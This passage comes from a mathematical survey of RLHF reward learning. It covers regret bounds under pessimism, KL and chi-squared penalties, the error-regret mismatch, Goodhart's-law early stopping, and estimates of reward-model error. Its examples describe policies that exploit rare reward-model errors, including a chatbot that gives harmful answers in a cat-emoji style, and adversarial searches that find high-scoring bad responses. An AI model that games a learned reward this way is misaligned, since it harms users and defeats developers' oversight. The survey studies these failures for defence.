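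The guarantee follows from the inequality for regret, with the worst-case score in place of the learned reward. As long as θ* is in the set, no policy's worst-case score exceeds its true reward relative to the baseline. The second bracket is therefore never positive, and only the error on the best policy remains. Theorem 3.2 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

regret ≤ C √[(d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²] × √(z*ᵀ(Σ_D + λI)⁻¹z*),

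where z* is z_π for the best policy. Zhu and colleagues call the last factor the concentratability coefficient. It measures how well the comparisons cover the difference between the best policy and the baseline, and the coverage of all other policies is irrelevant. The same bound holds for the loss relative to any other policy, with that policy's coverage in place of the best policy's.

The guarantee is useful only when this coefficient is small. With 4,096 weights, 40 million comparisons, LB = 1 and the proof's factor of 2 as the constant, the bound on the regret is about 0.19 times the coefficient, while the largest possible regret is 2. A coefficient of 1 therefore gives a useful guarantee, but a coefficient of 10 raises the bound to about 1.9, which is almost no guarantee. The squared coefficient of the compared pairs averages exactly d (here 4,096) when Σ_D is invertible, so a typical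 pair has a coefficient of about 64. A policy's coefficient can be lower because it uses an average over prompts, in which features with opposite signs cancel.

Whether pessimism works can depend on the choice of baseline. The table shows the worst-case rewards in the four-response example after a million comparisons, at 95 percent confidence. The second weight is known to within about 0.03, but one comparison leaves the first weight limited only by B.

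| Response | Worst-case reward relative to a₃ | Worst-case reward relative to a₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | −1.4 | 0.07 |
| a₂ | −1.5 | 0 |
| a₃ | 0 | −1.4 |
| a₄ | 0.07 | −1.3 |

With a₃ as the baseline, pessimism picks a₄, the best response. With fewer than about 80,000 comparisons, it would pick a₃ and lose 0.1. With a₂ as the baseline, it picks a₁ and loses 1, whichever way the single comparison went. Simply maximising the learned reward loses less, 0.27 on average.

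Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the baseline, but here that vector belongs to a₂, which appears in every comparison. Their theorem still holds, but its bound never shrinks because the data cover the best response poorly relative to a₂. Pessimism then guarantees only that the policy is not much worse than a₂. The baseline should therefore be a response that developers would accept if the data didn't support a different one.

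No method can improve much on the rate in Theorem 3.2 under the same coverage. By Theorem 3.10, every method has a regret of at least order Λ√(d/n) on some problems whose coefficient is at most Λ, once n is large enough. The proof uses d/3 prompts with three responses each. On each prompt, a₁ is either slightly better or slightly worse than a₂, but only a share 2/Λ² of the comparisons involve a₁. That leaves about 6n/(dΛ²) informative comparisons per prompt, too few to detect a difference smaller than about Λ√(d/n). Any method must therefore guess which response is better. It guesses wrong on a fair share of the prompts and loses about that much reward on each. All the rewards in the construction are close together, so the result does not show whether the factor of 1/γ in the upper bound is necessary.

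### Covering every direction instead

Chen and colleagues, in their paper on the tighter bound, limit regret without pessimism. Their Theorem 3 starts from the same inequality. If the reward changes by at most b₁ per unit of parameter distance, each bracket is at most b₁ times the Euclidean length of the parameter error, which gives

regret ≤ 2b₁ ‖θ̂ − θ*‖_(Σ_D + λI) / √(λ + α),

where α is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_D. If α stays above a fixed positive value as n grows, the regret of a linear reward model goes to zero like 1/√n, even for a policy that simply maximises the learned reward.

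This is consistent with the four-response example, where α is 1/n if we drop the unused third feature. The semi-norm error shrinks like 1/√n, but dividing by √α multiplies it by √n, so the bound stays constant. With the third feature included, α is zero and the bound gives no guarantee. Pessimism requires the data to cover only the best policy relative to the baseline, whereas Chen and colleagues' theorem requires coverage of every direction.

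Covering every direction takes many comparisons. With 4,096 weights, the smallest eigenvalue can be at most 4L²/4,096, because the eigenvalues sum to at most 4L². Even if it reaches that maximum, and LB = 1, guaranteeing a regret of at most 0.1 takes about 150 billion comparisons.

Chen and colleagues argue that pessimism can also fail when α is zero. In their example, people compare only three of four responses. The fourth has a reward of 1 and a feature the others lack, while the best of the other three has a reward of 0. Pessimism never picks the fourth response, so it loses 1 in reward. But the data would look the same if the fourth response had a reward of −1, and then picking it would be a mistake. The example shows that the comparisons must cover the best response, but it doesn't show that they must cover every direction. Given enough comparisons, pessimism would still do nearly as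 well as the best of the three compared responses.

### Chi-squared regularization

Developers can't easily apply this form of pessimism to a large network. The set of plausible parameters is hard to describe. Even for a linear reward, the penalty depends on the average over prompts, so they can't choose the response to each prompt separately. Zhu and colleagues regard the KL penalty in InstructGPT as a practical substitute.

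Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak for this and propose a different one. They assume that both responses in each comparison come from the reference policy, and measure the coverage of a policy π by

C^π = average of π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) over responses drawn from π.

If a policy always gives a response that the reference policy gives 1 percent of the time, its coverage coefficient is 100. Larger values mean worse coverage. This coefficient doesn't require feature vectors, but it doesn't account for what we may learn about one response from another with similar features.

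The coefficient C^π limits how much reward error carries over to a new policy π. Let ε be the root-mean-square error in the learned reward differences between pairs of reference responses. If one response in each pair comes from π instead, the average error is at most ε√C^π, by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. With a coefficient of 100, the average error can therefore be up to ten times ε.

This suggests maximising the average learned reward minus β × C^π. Up to constants, the penalty is the chi-squared divergence between the policy and the reference policy. Write C* for the coefficient of the policy we want to compete with and Ĉ for that of the chosen policy. Applying the error limit to both policies gives

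regret ≤ ε√C* + βC* + (ε√Ĉ − βĈ).

The last term is at most ε²/(4β), however large Ĉ is. A policy that moves to unfamiliar responses may gain undeserved learned reward, but the penalty eventually grows faster than that gain, so the penalty acts as a form of pessimism. With β = ε/(2√C*), the bound becomes 2ε√C*. Developers rarely know C*, but they can set β = ε/2 instead, which gives a bound that grows in proportion to C* rather than its square root.

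For long texts, the single best response may have a tiny probability under the reference policy, which makes C* very large. The guarantee also covers comparisons with weaker policies. For example, a policy that picks the truly best of 16 reference responses has a coefficient of about 8.3. If ε is 0.05 and β is tuned for this comparison, the trained policy loses at most 0.29 against it.

Huang and colleagues turn the idea into an algorithm called χPO, which needs no separate reward model. It changes one line of direct preference optimization, replacing log(π/π_ref) with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref). They keep the logarithm because a chi-squared penalty alone can give some responses zero probability, and the policy would then not determine their rewards.

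If the rewards lie between 0 and R, the new penalty lets the policy multiply a response's probability by at most about 1 + R/β, compared with up to e^(R/β) for the KL penalty alone. With R/β = 10, these factors are about 11 and 22,000. A wrongly scored response that the reference policy gives once in a million could rise to about 2 percent under the KL penalty, but only to about 0.001 percent under the new one. The same limit applies to rare good responses.

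Their Theorem 3.1 bounds the regret of χPO, with a tuned β, by a constant times

V e^(2R) √(C* log(N/δ)/n),

where N is the number of candidate policies and V limits the reward differences that these policies imply. The theorem assumes Bradley-Terry choices and a class of policies that contains the best one under the new penalty. At best V is proportional to R, and then increasing R from 1 to 5 multiplies the required number of comparisons by more than 200 million. Huang and colleagues call this exponential growth intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model, although methods that gather comparisons during training can avoid it.

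There is less agreement about a simpler remedy. In the monograph *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and colleagues describe value-incentivized preference optimization. With a fixed dataset, the method fits the reward model with a penalty for predicting a large improvement over a chosen calibration policy. This amounts to adding a term to direct preference optimization that pulls the new policy towards the calibration policy. Huang and colleagues analyse the version that uses the reference policy as the calibration policy. They find that it can fail even when the data cover a good policy, unless the class of policies is convex, a condition language models do not meet.

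When developers can collect new comparisons during training, the same method reverses the sign of the penalty and favours reward models that predict a large improvement. If the prediction is wrong, the new comparisons show the error. For linear rewards, the monograph guarantees that the average regret over T rounds falls like 1/√T, but with a constant of e^(2R + R/β), where R is now the bound on the size of the rewards. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the constant is about 160,000. A later variant avoids the exponential by comparing responses from the current policy with those from the previous one, but its rate is somewhat slower.

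### Dropping pessimism under a KL penalty

In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu and colleagues prove that pessimism, an allowance for uncertainty in the learned reward, is unnecessary if the objective includes the KL penalty. Developers can fit the reward by maximum likelihood and train on it directly. The paper defines regret as how far a policy falls short of the highest achievable value of (true reward − β × KL divergence).

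If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the KL penalty has weight β, the best policy for any candidate reward gives each response between e^(−1/β) and e^(1/β) times as often as the reference policy does. Data that cover the reference policy therefore cover every policy that training could produce, up to that factor. This coverage makes pessimism unnecessary, as in Chen and colleagues' theorem on greedy policies.

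The penalised objective is also nearly flat around its optimum, so small reward errors lower it very little. Suppose two responses are equally good and equally likely under the reference policy, and β = 1. An error of 0.1 in their reward difference changes the probabilities from 50–50 to 52.5–47.5, which lowers the objective by 0.00125. An error of 0.01 lowers it by a hundredth as much. Regret scales with the squared reward error, which shrinks like 1/n, so regret also shrinks like 1/n rather than 1/√n.

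Their Theorem 4 guarantees a regret of at most ε, now a target chosen by the developer, with probability at least 1 − δ once the number of comparisons reaches

(6/β) e^(2/β + 1) × C₀ × log(N/δ)/ε.

N is the number of candidate rewards, one of which must be the true reward. C₀ is the largest ratio between how often the reference policy would produce a pair of responses and how often that pair appears in the data. This ratio is 1 if the data match the reference policy exactly, and infinite if they omit any response that the policy can give.

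If the reference policy gives all four responses equally often, the four-response example falls into the second case, because no comparison includes a₄. With β = 1, the penalised regret is about 0.60 whenever a₂ wins its single comparison, even for very large n.

The constant grows quickly as the penalty weakens. With a million candidate rewards, δ = 0.05, C₀ = 1 and a target of 0.01, the theorem requires about 200,000 comparisons for β = 1, 3 billion for β = 0.2 and 130 trillion for β = 0.1. Wu and colleagues ran simulations with six responses and five-dimensional features, in which the simple method did almost as well as methods that seek out uncertain responses. But these simulations used β = 1, where the factor e^(1/β) is only 2.7, and collected new comparisons throughout training.

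A policy with small penalised regret can still lose a lot of true reward, because the penalty keeps it from always giving the best response. If the reference policy gives that response with probability p, the best penalised policy can lose up to β log(1/p) in true reward. When p is 1 in 1,000, this limit is 0.69 with β = 0.1. Lowering β to 0.01 reduces the limit to 0.07, but the theorem would then require about 10⁹³ comparisons.

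## When a small average error hides a large loss

The guarantees for policies assume both a small reward error and a condition on which responses the data cover. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) examine what a small average error guarantees without that condition. They use the term error-regret mismatch for cases where a reward model is accurate on its training distribution but leads to a policy with high regret.

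### When a data distribution is safe

The setting includes tasks with many steps, so the data distribution D assigns a probability to each state-action pair. For a chatbot, the state is the prompt and the action is the complete response. Reward error is the average of |r̂ − r*| under D, divided by the range of the true reward r*. Regret is divided by the gap between the best and worst policies, so it runs from 0 to 1.

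A distribution D is safe, for a given error limit ε and allowed regret, if every reward model with an average error of at most ε on D leads only to policies with less than the allowed regret. A single reward model that meets the error limit but leads to a policy with too much regret makes D unsafe, even if training would almost never produce that model.

Theorem 3.1 is encouraging. If D gives every state-action pair a positive probability, then D is safe for some positive ε. Proposition 3.2 gives a sufficient value:

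ε < (1/√2) × [(1 − discount factor) × range of J / range of r*] × (smallest probability in D) × (allowed regret),

where the range of J is the gap in total discounted reward between the best and worst policies. The factor in square brackets is at most 1. Fluri and colleagues show that no limit more than √2 times larger would work in general.

Suppose the rarest pair has a probability of one in a million, the allowed regret is 0.1 and the factor in brackets is 1. Then the average error ε must be below about 7 × 10⁻⁸. If the average error falls like 1/√n with all constants set to 1, reaching that level takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ comparisons, or about five million times the 40 million pairs of Skywork-Reward-V2.

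The case of a single prompt shows why the rarest response matters. A policy that maximizes the learned reward can pick a response whose true reward is 0.1 below the best only if the learned reward ranks that response at least as high as the best one. The errors on the two responses must then add up to at least 0.1. If every response has a probability of at least one in a million, the average error is at least 10⁻⁷. When the average error is smaller than that, optimizing the learned reward loses less than 0.1 in true reward.

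The number of comparisons is enormous in large part because the calculation uses the average absolute error. The bounds for linear rewards limit the root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large errors on rare responses. In the same example, two errors that add up to 0.1 make the root-mean-square error at least 7 × 10⁻⁵. If the error shrinks as 1/√n, about 200 million comparisons would rule out an error this large. The rare response would then appear a few hundred times, roughly as many as one would expect to need. The real constants are larger than 1, but the two calculations still differ by a factor of a million.

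### A reward model that is wrong about one rare style

Theorem 3.1 shows that, for a fixed data distribution, a small enough ε makes the distribution safe. The negative results instead start with a fixed ε and show that some data distributions are unsafe. By Proposition 3.3, a data distribution D is unsafe if some policy has more than the allowed regret and the state-action pairs it uses have a total probability below ε under D.

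The proof constructs a bad reward model that matches the true reward everywhere except on the pairs that the bad policy uses, which get the highest possible reward. The error on each altered pair is at most 1, as a fraction of the range, so the average error is below ε. But the bad policy earns the highest learned reward at every step, so it is optimal for this reward model.

Fluri and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. The training data contain many harmful answers in ordinary styles, which the reward model scores correctly, but hardly any in which a cat emoji replaces every space. Suppose a refusal is worth 1 and a harmful answer 0, one training response in 100,000 is a harmful answer in the emoji style, and the reward model scores such answers at 1.1. The average error is 0.000011, but the policy that maximizes the learned reward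 always gives the harmful answer in the emoji style, so its regret is 1.

Collecting data on the emoji style would fix this error, but there may be many other harmful styles. Corollary 3.4 covers the case where at least 1/ε policies (a thousand, if ε = 0.001) all have high regret and share no state-action pairs. Since the probabilities in D add up to 1, at least one of these policies must use pairs with a total probability of at most ε, so no data distribution is safe in this case.

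This does not contradict Theorem 3.1. A distribution that covers the thousand styles evenly is unsafe for ε = 0.001 but safe for a smaller ε. More comparisons can reduce the error to that level, but the accuracy needed rises with the number of styles.

Under Theorem 3.5, when policies are trained without a penalty, D is safe if and only if it satisfies a certain set of linear inequalities. Developers can't use this test in practice because the inequalities depend on the true reward.

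### Adding a KL penalty

Fluri and colleagues prove that a KL penalty does not remove the problem. Their Theorem 6.1 covers standard RLHF, where both compared responses come from the reference policy and the reward model predicts people's choices. For any distribution of prompts, the data are unsafe if every prompt has a sufficiently bad response that the reference policy gives with sufficiently low but positive probability.

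A response that the reference policy gives with probability p becomes common under the best penalized policy only if its learned reward exceeds that of the alternatives by about β log(1/p). As p falls, the required lead grows slowly, while the share of comparisons that could expose an error in the response's reward falls in proportion to p.

The table continues the example in which the refusal is worth 1 and the harmful answer is worth 0, with β = 0.1. It shows how much higher the learned reward must be for the harmful answer than for the refusal for the trained policy to produce the harmful answer 95 percent of the time. The last column shows how much this error adds to the average training loss.

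| Probability under the reference policy | Lead needed in learned reward | Increase in average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.0009 |
| 1 in a million | 1.68 | 0.0000016 |
| 1 in a trillion | 3.06 | 3 × 10⁻¹² |

The theorem can hold alongside the positive guarantees for KL-penalized training, such as the one in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*. The results seem to conflict, but they make different assumptions and fix their quantities in a different order.

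The positive guarantees assume a limit on the size of the learned reward, whereas Fluri and colleagues allow any function. If learned rewards must lie between 0 and 1, no response can have a lead of 1.68, so the one-in-a-million answer stays rare. Developers can always enforce such a limit by clipping or normalizing the scores, as Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) point out in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*. But clipping protects less as the penalty weakens. With β = 0.05, the necessary lead is only 0.84, which the clipped reward allows.

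Positive guarantees and Theorem 6.1 also fix their quantities in a different order. A positive guarantee fixes the reference policy, the class of rewards and β, and then states how many comparisons are enough. Theorem 6.1 fixes the reward model's accuracy and β, and then describes reference policies for which that accuracy is too low. For any particular reference policy that gives every response some probability, enough comparisons will make the reward model so accurate that the theorem no longer applies to that policy.

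How many are enough depends on the rare responses. Zhao and colleagues collect comparisons in two stages, starting with responses from the reference policy and continuing with responses from a policy trained on the first results. Their Theorem 4.7 requires a number of first-stage comparisons of order

(1/β²) × D² × e^B × log(N/δ),

where N is the size of a finite set of rewards that approximates the whole class, B limits the rewards and D² (unrelated to the distribution D) measures coverage. It compares the squared error that two candidate rewards can have on a single response with their average squared error under the reference policy. If the candidates can differ on a single one-in-a-million response, D² is about a million. With β = 0.1, B = 1, a million candidates and δ = 0.05, the first stage needs about 5 billion comparisons, ignoring an unstated constant. The second stage needs only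 about 46,000 to bring the penalized regret down to 0.01.

Recent guarantees need weaker assumptions about the data. According to *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026), in one-step problems the data must cover the best penalized policy, and covering it is enough. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) extends the analysis to tasks with several steps. An earlier bound on how poorly the reference policy can cover the best penalized policy grew like e^(H(H+1)/β) for H steps, which is about 10¹³ for five steps and β = 1. The paper replaces it with a smaller bound and proves that its method can learn from the reference policy's data without a separate coverage assumption. These guarantees all concern the penalized objective, not ordinary regret.

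### Rare errors without a size limit

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows what the KL penalty does when reward errors can be extremely large. The paper defines the learned reward as the true reward plus an error, and examines how quickly errors become rarer under the reference policy as they get larger.

Suppose the chance of an error above t under the reference policy is 1/t², a heavy-tailed distribution. Another policy could give responses with errors above a million once in 100,000 times. This adds at least 10 to its average learned reward, but its KL divergence from the reference policy is only about 0.00015. Its true reward is about the same as the reference policy's, because the two almost never behave differently. If the chance of an error above t were e^(−t) instead, the same policy would have a KL divergence of about 10.

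Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed learned reward, some policy has an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. But if the errors and the true reward are light-tailed and independent, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty makes the true reward grow without limit. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the cases in between. As the errors become heavier-tailed relative to the goal, stronger optimization first stops helping and then becomes harmful.

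The evidence for heavy tails in current reward models is weak. Kwa and colleagues examined a small OpenAssistant model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling model, whose scores on 16,000 texts from a Llama chatbot were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with very high scores. Using the best sequence 1 percent of the time would raise the average score by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of more than 13. A light-tailed score suggests light-tailed errors, but it does not show that the errors are independent of true quality, as the positive theorem requires.

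### Does training find the bad reward model?

Fluri and colleagues treat reward learning and policy training as black boxes. They show that a bad reward model with low error exists, but not that training would find it. In a summary of the paper on the forum LessWrong, Lukas Fluri acknowledges that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and that nobody yet knows how many of the errors in practice come from this mechanism. He suggests it might explain jailbreaks and calls the results "weak evidence" that current methods are not ready for high-stakes uses.

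Among reward models with a small average error, maximum likelihood favors those that better explain the observed comparisons. In 40 million comparisons of responses to that prompt, about 80 would include the one-in-a-million harmful answer with a learned lead of 1.68. The choices in those comparisons would be about 10²⁸ times as likely under the true reward as under the bad reward model, so training would almost certainly reject the bad model. But with 100,000 comparisons, there is an 82 percent chance that the answer never appears. Its score then depends entirely on how the reward model generalizes from other answers.

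The worst-case construction assumes that a reward model can change its score for one style without changing its scores for any others. A linear reward can't do this if the style shares its features with other answers. A network that has learned to recognize instructions for making a bomb might also recognize them with emojis between the words. But it might equally have learned to reward a cheerful tone, and then the error on the emoji style would arise naturally. We can't tell from the average error on D which of these happened.

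*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) also constructs hard cases, but by choosing the true reward rather than the reward model. The proof uses pairs of true rewards that disagree about which of two responses is better but produce such similar data that no method can reliably tell them apart. For every learning method, some true reward leads to regret of order √(Cε) plus a sampling term, where C is large if the data cover the responses poorly and ε here is the error the paper allows in approximating the reward. A better learning method can therefore help only if its assumptions suit the actual preferences.

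Policy training may also fail to find a rare response that the reward model overrates. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies policy gradient training, which raises the probability of responses that score above average. In the paper's simplified model, each response's effect on training is proportional to its current probability. If two responses have unrelated features and the learned reward is higher by 1 for the rare one, that response takes about 50 units of training time to reach a probability of 50 percent when it starts at 1 percent, and about 500,000 units when it starts at one in a million.

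Their Proposition 2 covers any set of wrongly scored responses. If the initial policy gives the set a small enough total probability, training on the learned reward and training on the true reward produce nearly identical policies up to a chosen time T. But the permitted probability falls exponentially with T. If feature vectors have length at most 1, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the two policies may differ by up to 1 percent, the limit is about 5 × 10⁻⁷ for T = 1 and 2 × 10⁻¹¹ for T = 2.

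Fluri and colleagues assume that the policy fully optimizes the learned reward, so the two results are compatible. Shang and colleagues also assume exact gradients, a single prompt and a policy that is linear in fixed features. When responses share features, raising the probability of one can raise that of another, so a policy that learns to use a few emojis may become more likely to use many. The total probability of a thousand rare styles with the same error also might not be small.

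Tests on actual reward models suggest that a policy trained to look for bad responses with high scores finds them easily, but that a policy is less likely to reach them by accident. In a synthetic test in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a dedicated search found such responses for at least 99 percent of prompts, while ordinary over-optimization found them for about 8 percent.

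### The geometry of Goodhart's law

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023; published at ICLR 2024) explains why training on an imperfect reward can first raise the true reward and then lower it. The paper represents each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving later steps less weight. A policy's average reward is a linear function of these frequencies, and the possible frequencies form a shape with flat sides.

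For one prompt with three responses, the possible probability distributions form a triangle with one response at each corner. Suppose the learned rewards of A, B and C are 1, 0.9 and 0, while their true rewards are 0.4, 1 and 0. Training starts in the middle and moves in the direction in which the learned reward rises fastest. At first, it mainly moves probability away from C, which raises both rewards. When C's probability reaches zero, training has reached the edge of the triangle between A and B. It can then raise the learned reward further only by moving along that edge toward A.

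The last column of the table shows a different true reward, with A worth 1 and B worth 0.4.

| Stage of training | Chances of A, B and C | Learned reward | True reward if B is best | True reward if A is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Reaching the edge | 53%, 47%, 0% | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| End | 100%, 0%, 0% | 1 | 0.40 | 1 |

Karwowski and colleagues measure reward error with one of the STARC distances, the angle between the two reward vectors once harmless differences are removed. In the example, this angle is 42 degrees if B is best and 31 degrees if A is best.

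Suppose developers know the angle between the learned and true rewards is at most θ. If training moves at an angle a to the learned reward, its angle to the true reward could be as large as a + θ. The true reward is certain to rise only if a + θ is below 90 degrees, or equivalently if cos a > sin θ. Here cos a is the learned reward gained per unit of distance, divided by the length of the learned reward vector. The early-stopping rule is therefore to stop training when this ratio falls below sin θ.

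With θ = 42 degrees, sin θ is 0.67. The ratio is 1 until training reaches the edge and 0.09 afterwards, so the rule stops training at the edge. The developers can't tell whether A or B is best. Stopping there avoids a fall from 0.68 to 0.40 if B is best, but gives up a rise from 0.72 to 1 if A is.

Their Proposition 5 bounds the regret of the stopped policy. If both reward vectors have length 1, the regret is at most

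(diameter of the set of policies) − (distance from the starting policy) × cos θ.

No policy can improve on the starting policy by more than the diameter. If training stops at the first edge, it has already gained the distance times cos θ, so the regret is at most the difference between the two. In the example where B is best, this bound is 0.79 in the original reward units, and the actual regret is 0.32. The proposition as printed does not require stopping at the first edge, but it should, because if training continued to A, the formula would give 0.57 while the actual regret would be 0.60.

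In experiments on small simulated tasks, the true reward fell after an initial rise in 19.3 percent of cases. The stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule also needs a correct upper limit on the angle. If the limit is too small, training can lower the true reward as much as it would without the rule.

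Reward learning does not easily provide such a limit, because the angle counts every response equally, including those that the training data almost never contain. A large error on the emoji style could produce a large angle even if the average error on the data is tiny. To bound the angle from the average error, developers would again have to divide by the probability of the rarest response.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) concludes that if a learned reward carries only limited information about the true one, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes it causes a catastrophe. But under mild conditions, for any amount of information, some reward improves on current performance if the agent's capabilities are sufficiently limited.

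### Measuring the angle where the data are

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses the correlation between the learned and true rewards under a base policy, usually the reference policy. This correlation is also the cosine of an angle, but it weights each response by how often the base policy gives it. An error on a rare response therefore barely lowers the correlation, so the guarantee has to account for rare responses in another way.

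It does so through the chi-squared divergence, χ², which is the coverage coefficient C^π minus 1. If the correlation is r, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the improvement in true reward over the base policy is at least

(1/r) × [improvement in learned reward − √((1 − r²)χ²)],

with each reward measured in its own standard deviations under the base policy.

Suppose r = 0.9, learned scores are normally distributed and the policy picks the higher-scoring of two base responses. The learned reward improves by 0.56 standard deviations and χ² is 1/3, so the true reward improves by at least 0.35. For a policy that always gives a one-in-a-million response, χ² is about a million, and the amount subtracted is 436 standard deviations. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) gives a tighter guarantee by finding the worst true reward that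 has the given correlation. For the policy that picks between two responses, it guarantees an improvement of at least 0.45.

Laidlaw and colleagues also compared the chi-squared penalty with the KL penalty in a language model experiment. They trained the policy on a small reward model and treated a larger one as the true reward. The base policy scored 16.4 on the larger model. Training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.2, while training with the best KL penalty raised it to 16.8 and with the best chi-squared penalty to 16.9. The difference between the two penalties was smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. In this test, a well-chosen KL penalty was enough to prevent the drop, even though it protects less well in the worst case.

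## Estimating the remaining error without seeing the true reward

Many safeguards against reward error require an estimate of its size. The early-stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues requires an upper bound on the angle between the learned and true rewards, and chi-squared regularization requires the root-mean-square error in reward differences. Nobody can measure either quantity directly because θ* can't be observed. Developers can instead check the reward model against more human choices, estimate how much it would change with different data, or run the whole procedure on an artificial problem where they know the true reward.

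### The ceiling on held-out accuracy

The simplest check is to measure how often a reward model predicts human choices it did not see in training. OpenAI divided InstructGPT's labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, these models predicted 72.4 percent of choices by labelers in the training groups and 69.6 percent of choices by labelers in the group left out.

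Even a perfect reward model would not match 100 percent of labels, because individual choices are noisy. For a given pair, let p be the chance that a labeler picks the response most labelers prefer, and let m = 2p − 1, which is 0 when labelers split evenly and 1 when they all agree. Two independent labelers agree with probability (1 + m²)/2. A reward model that always picks the majority's choice agrees with a single labeler with probability (1 + m)/2.

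InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time, so m² averages 0.452. If all pairs are equally hard, m is 0.67 and the ceiling on accuracy is 84 percent. But the labelers would agree just as often if 45 percent of the pairs had an obvious answer and the rest were coin tosses, and the ceiling would then be 72.6 percent. Other mixtures give ceilings in between. A reward model with 72.4 percent accuracy could therefore be 11 points below the best possible score or almost equal to it.

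Collecting four or more labels for each pair narrows this range. A third label alone doesn't help, because the chance that three labelers all agree also depends only on the average of m². *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for instruction following, collected four human judgments per pair. On its measure of agreement with human annotators, people scored 67.0 percent and an automated judge built on GPT-4 Turbo scored 67.4 percent. A judge can therefore score higher than people do by being less noisy than an individual person.

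The log loss on held-out choices has a similar problem. Its lowest possible value for InstructGPT's labelers is somewhere between 0.38 and 0.45, depending on the mix of easy and hard pairs. The difference in loss between two reward models is easier to interpret. If it is measured on the same large set of choices, it estimates how much closer one model is to people's choice probabilities, whatever the lowest possible loss is.

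### Confidence intervals from the likelihood

If the log-likelihood falls steeply as a weight moves away from its estimate, the data determine that weight precisely. For a linear reward, statisticians measure this curvature with the Fisher information,

I = (1/n) Σᵢ σ′(θ̂·zᵢ) zᵢzᵢᵀ,

which is the data covariance with each comparison weighted by the slope of the logistic function. An approximate 95 percent confidence interval for the reward difference of a pair with feature difference z is

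θ̂·z ± 1.96 √(zᵀI⁻¹z/n).

If one response beats another in 73 of 100 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in their rewards runs from 0.55 to 1.44. The interval's width depends on z, so the interval can show a gap that the data semi-norm misses. In the medical example, a million comparisons give an interval of about ±0.4 for the weight on the rarely tested warning and ±0.004 for the weight on brevity.

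The formula assumes that choices are independent, that they follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that n is large compared with the number of weights. Pairs taken from the same ranking are not independent. For rankings of nine nearly tied responses, intervals that treat the pairs as independent are too narrow by a factor of about 1.8. Developers can correct this by estimating the noise from whole rankings instead of single pairs.

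Such corrections do not help when the model of human choice is wrong. More data then only narrows the interval around the best-fitting reward, even if that reward puts two responses in the wrong order, as happens with cyclic preferences.

The Fisher information has no inverse when a network has more parameters than there are comparisons. Developers can still apply the formula to the last layer alone, but that ignores any error in the features computed by earlier layers. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that developers often choose comparisons based on earlier answers and collect them from annotators who differ. It describes finding intervals that remain valid under these conditions as a largely open problem.

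### Ensembles and conformal prediction

Ensembles are easier to apply to large networks. Developers train several reward models with different random seeds or different parts of the data, and treat the variance of their predictions as a sign of error. This assumes the models make different errors. In the example where no comparison tests brevity, the variance reveals the gap only if the models start training with different weights on brevity. If they all start from the same weight, they agree exactly and the variance gives no sign of error.

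Formenti and colleagues tested how well disagreement predicts error. They trained five preference models on separate sets of prompts, using a language model in place of human judges. On 37,614 held-out comparisons, the ensemble's accuracy was 92.0 percent in the tenth where its members agreed most and 59.4 percent in the tenth where they agreed least. Disagreement therefore helps predict error, but the tenth with the most disagreement contained only about 17 percent of all errors. A randomly chosen wrong prediction had higher variance than a randomly chosen correct one 67 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a useless signal.

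They then trained two policies to produce pairs of responses, and one policy aimed for as much disagreement as possible. Variance above a fixed threshold flagged about half of the pairs that the ensemble ordered wrongly. On the other half, the members largely agreed on the wrong order. Subtracting a multiple of the ensemble's uncertainty from the reward, a form of pessimism that the survey describes, would give little protection against those errors.

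Conformal prediction gives a guarantee that holds even if the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. Suppose developers set aside 1,000 labeled pairs and, for each, compute 1 minus the probability that the reward model gave to the person's actual choice. They take the 901st smallest of these numbers, say 0.7. For a new pair, they list every response that the reward model gives at least a 30 percent chance of winning, which is sometimes both responses. If the new pair comes from the same source as the 1,000, the list contains the person's choice at least 90 percent of the time.

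However, this guarantee covers only annotators' choices. The same method can't calibrate an interval for the true reward, because no labeled example shows its value. The guarantee is also an average over pairs, so a reward model could be wrong about every dangerous request if such requests are rare enough. Policy training breaks the assumption that new pairs resemble the calibration pairs. Reweighting the calibration pairs can correct for a known change in how often responses occur, but not for kinds of responses that are missing from those pairs. And if annotators consistently miss a hidden error, the method predicts their mistaken choices.

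### Experiments with a known reward

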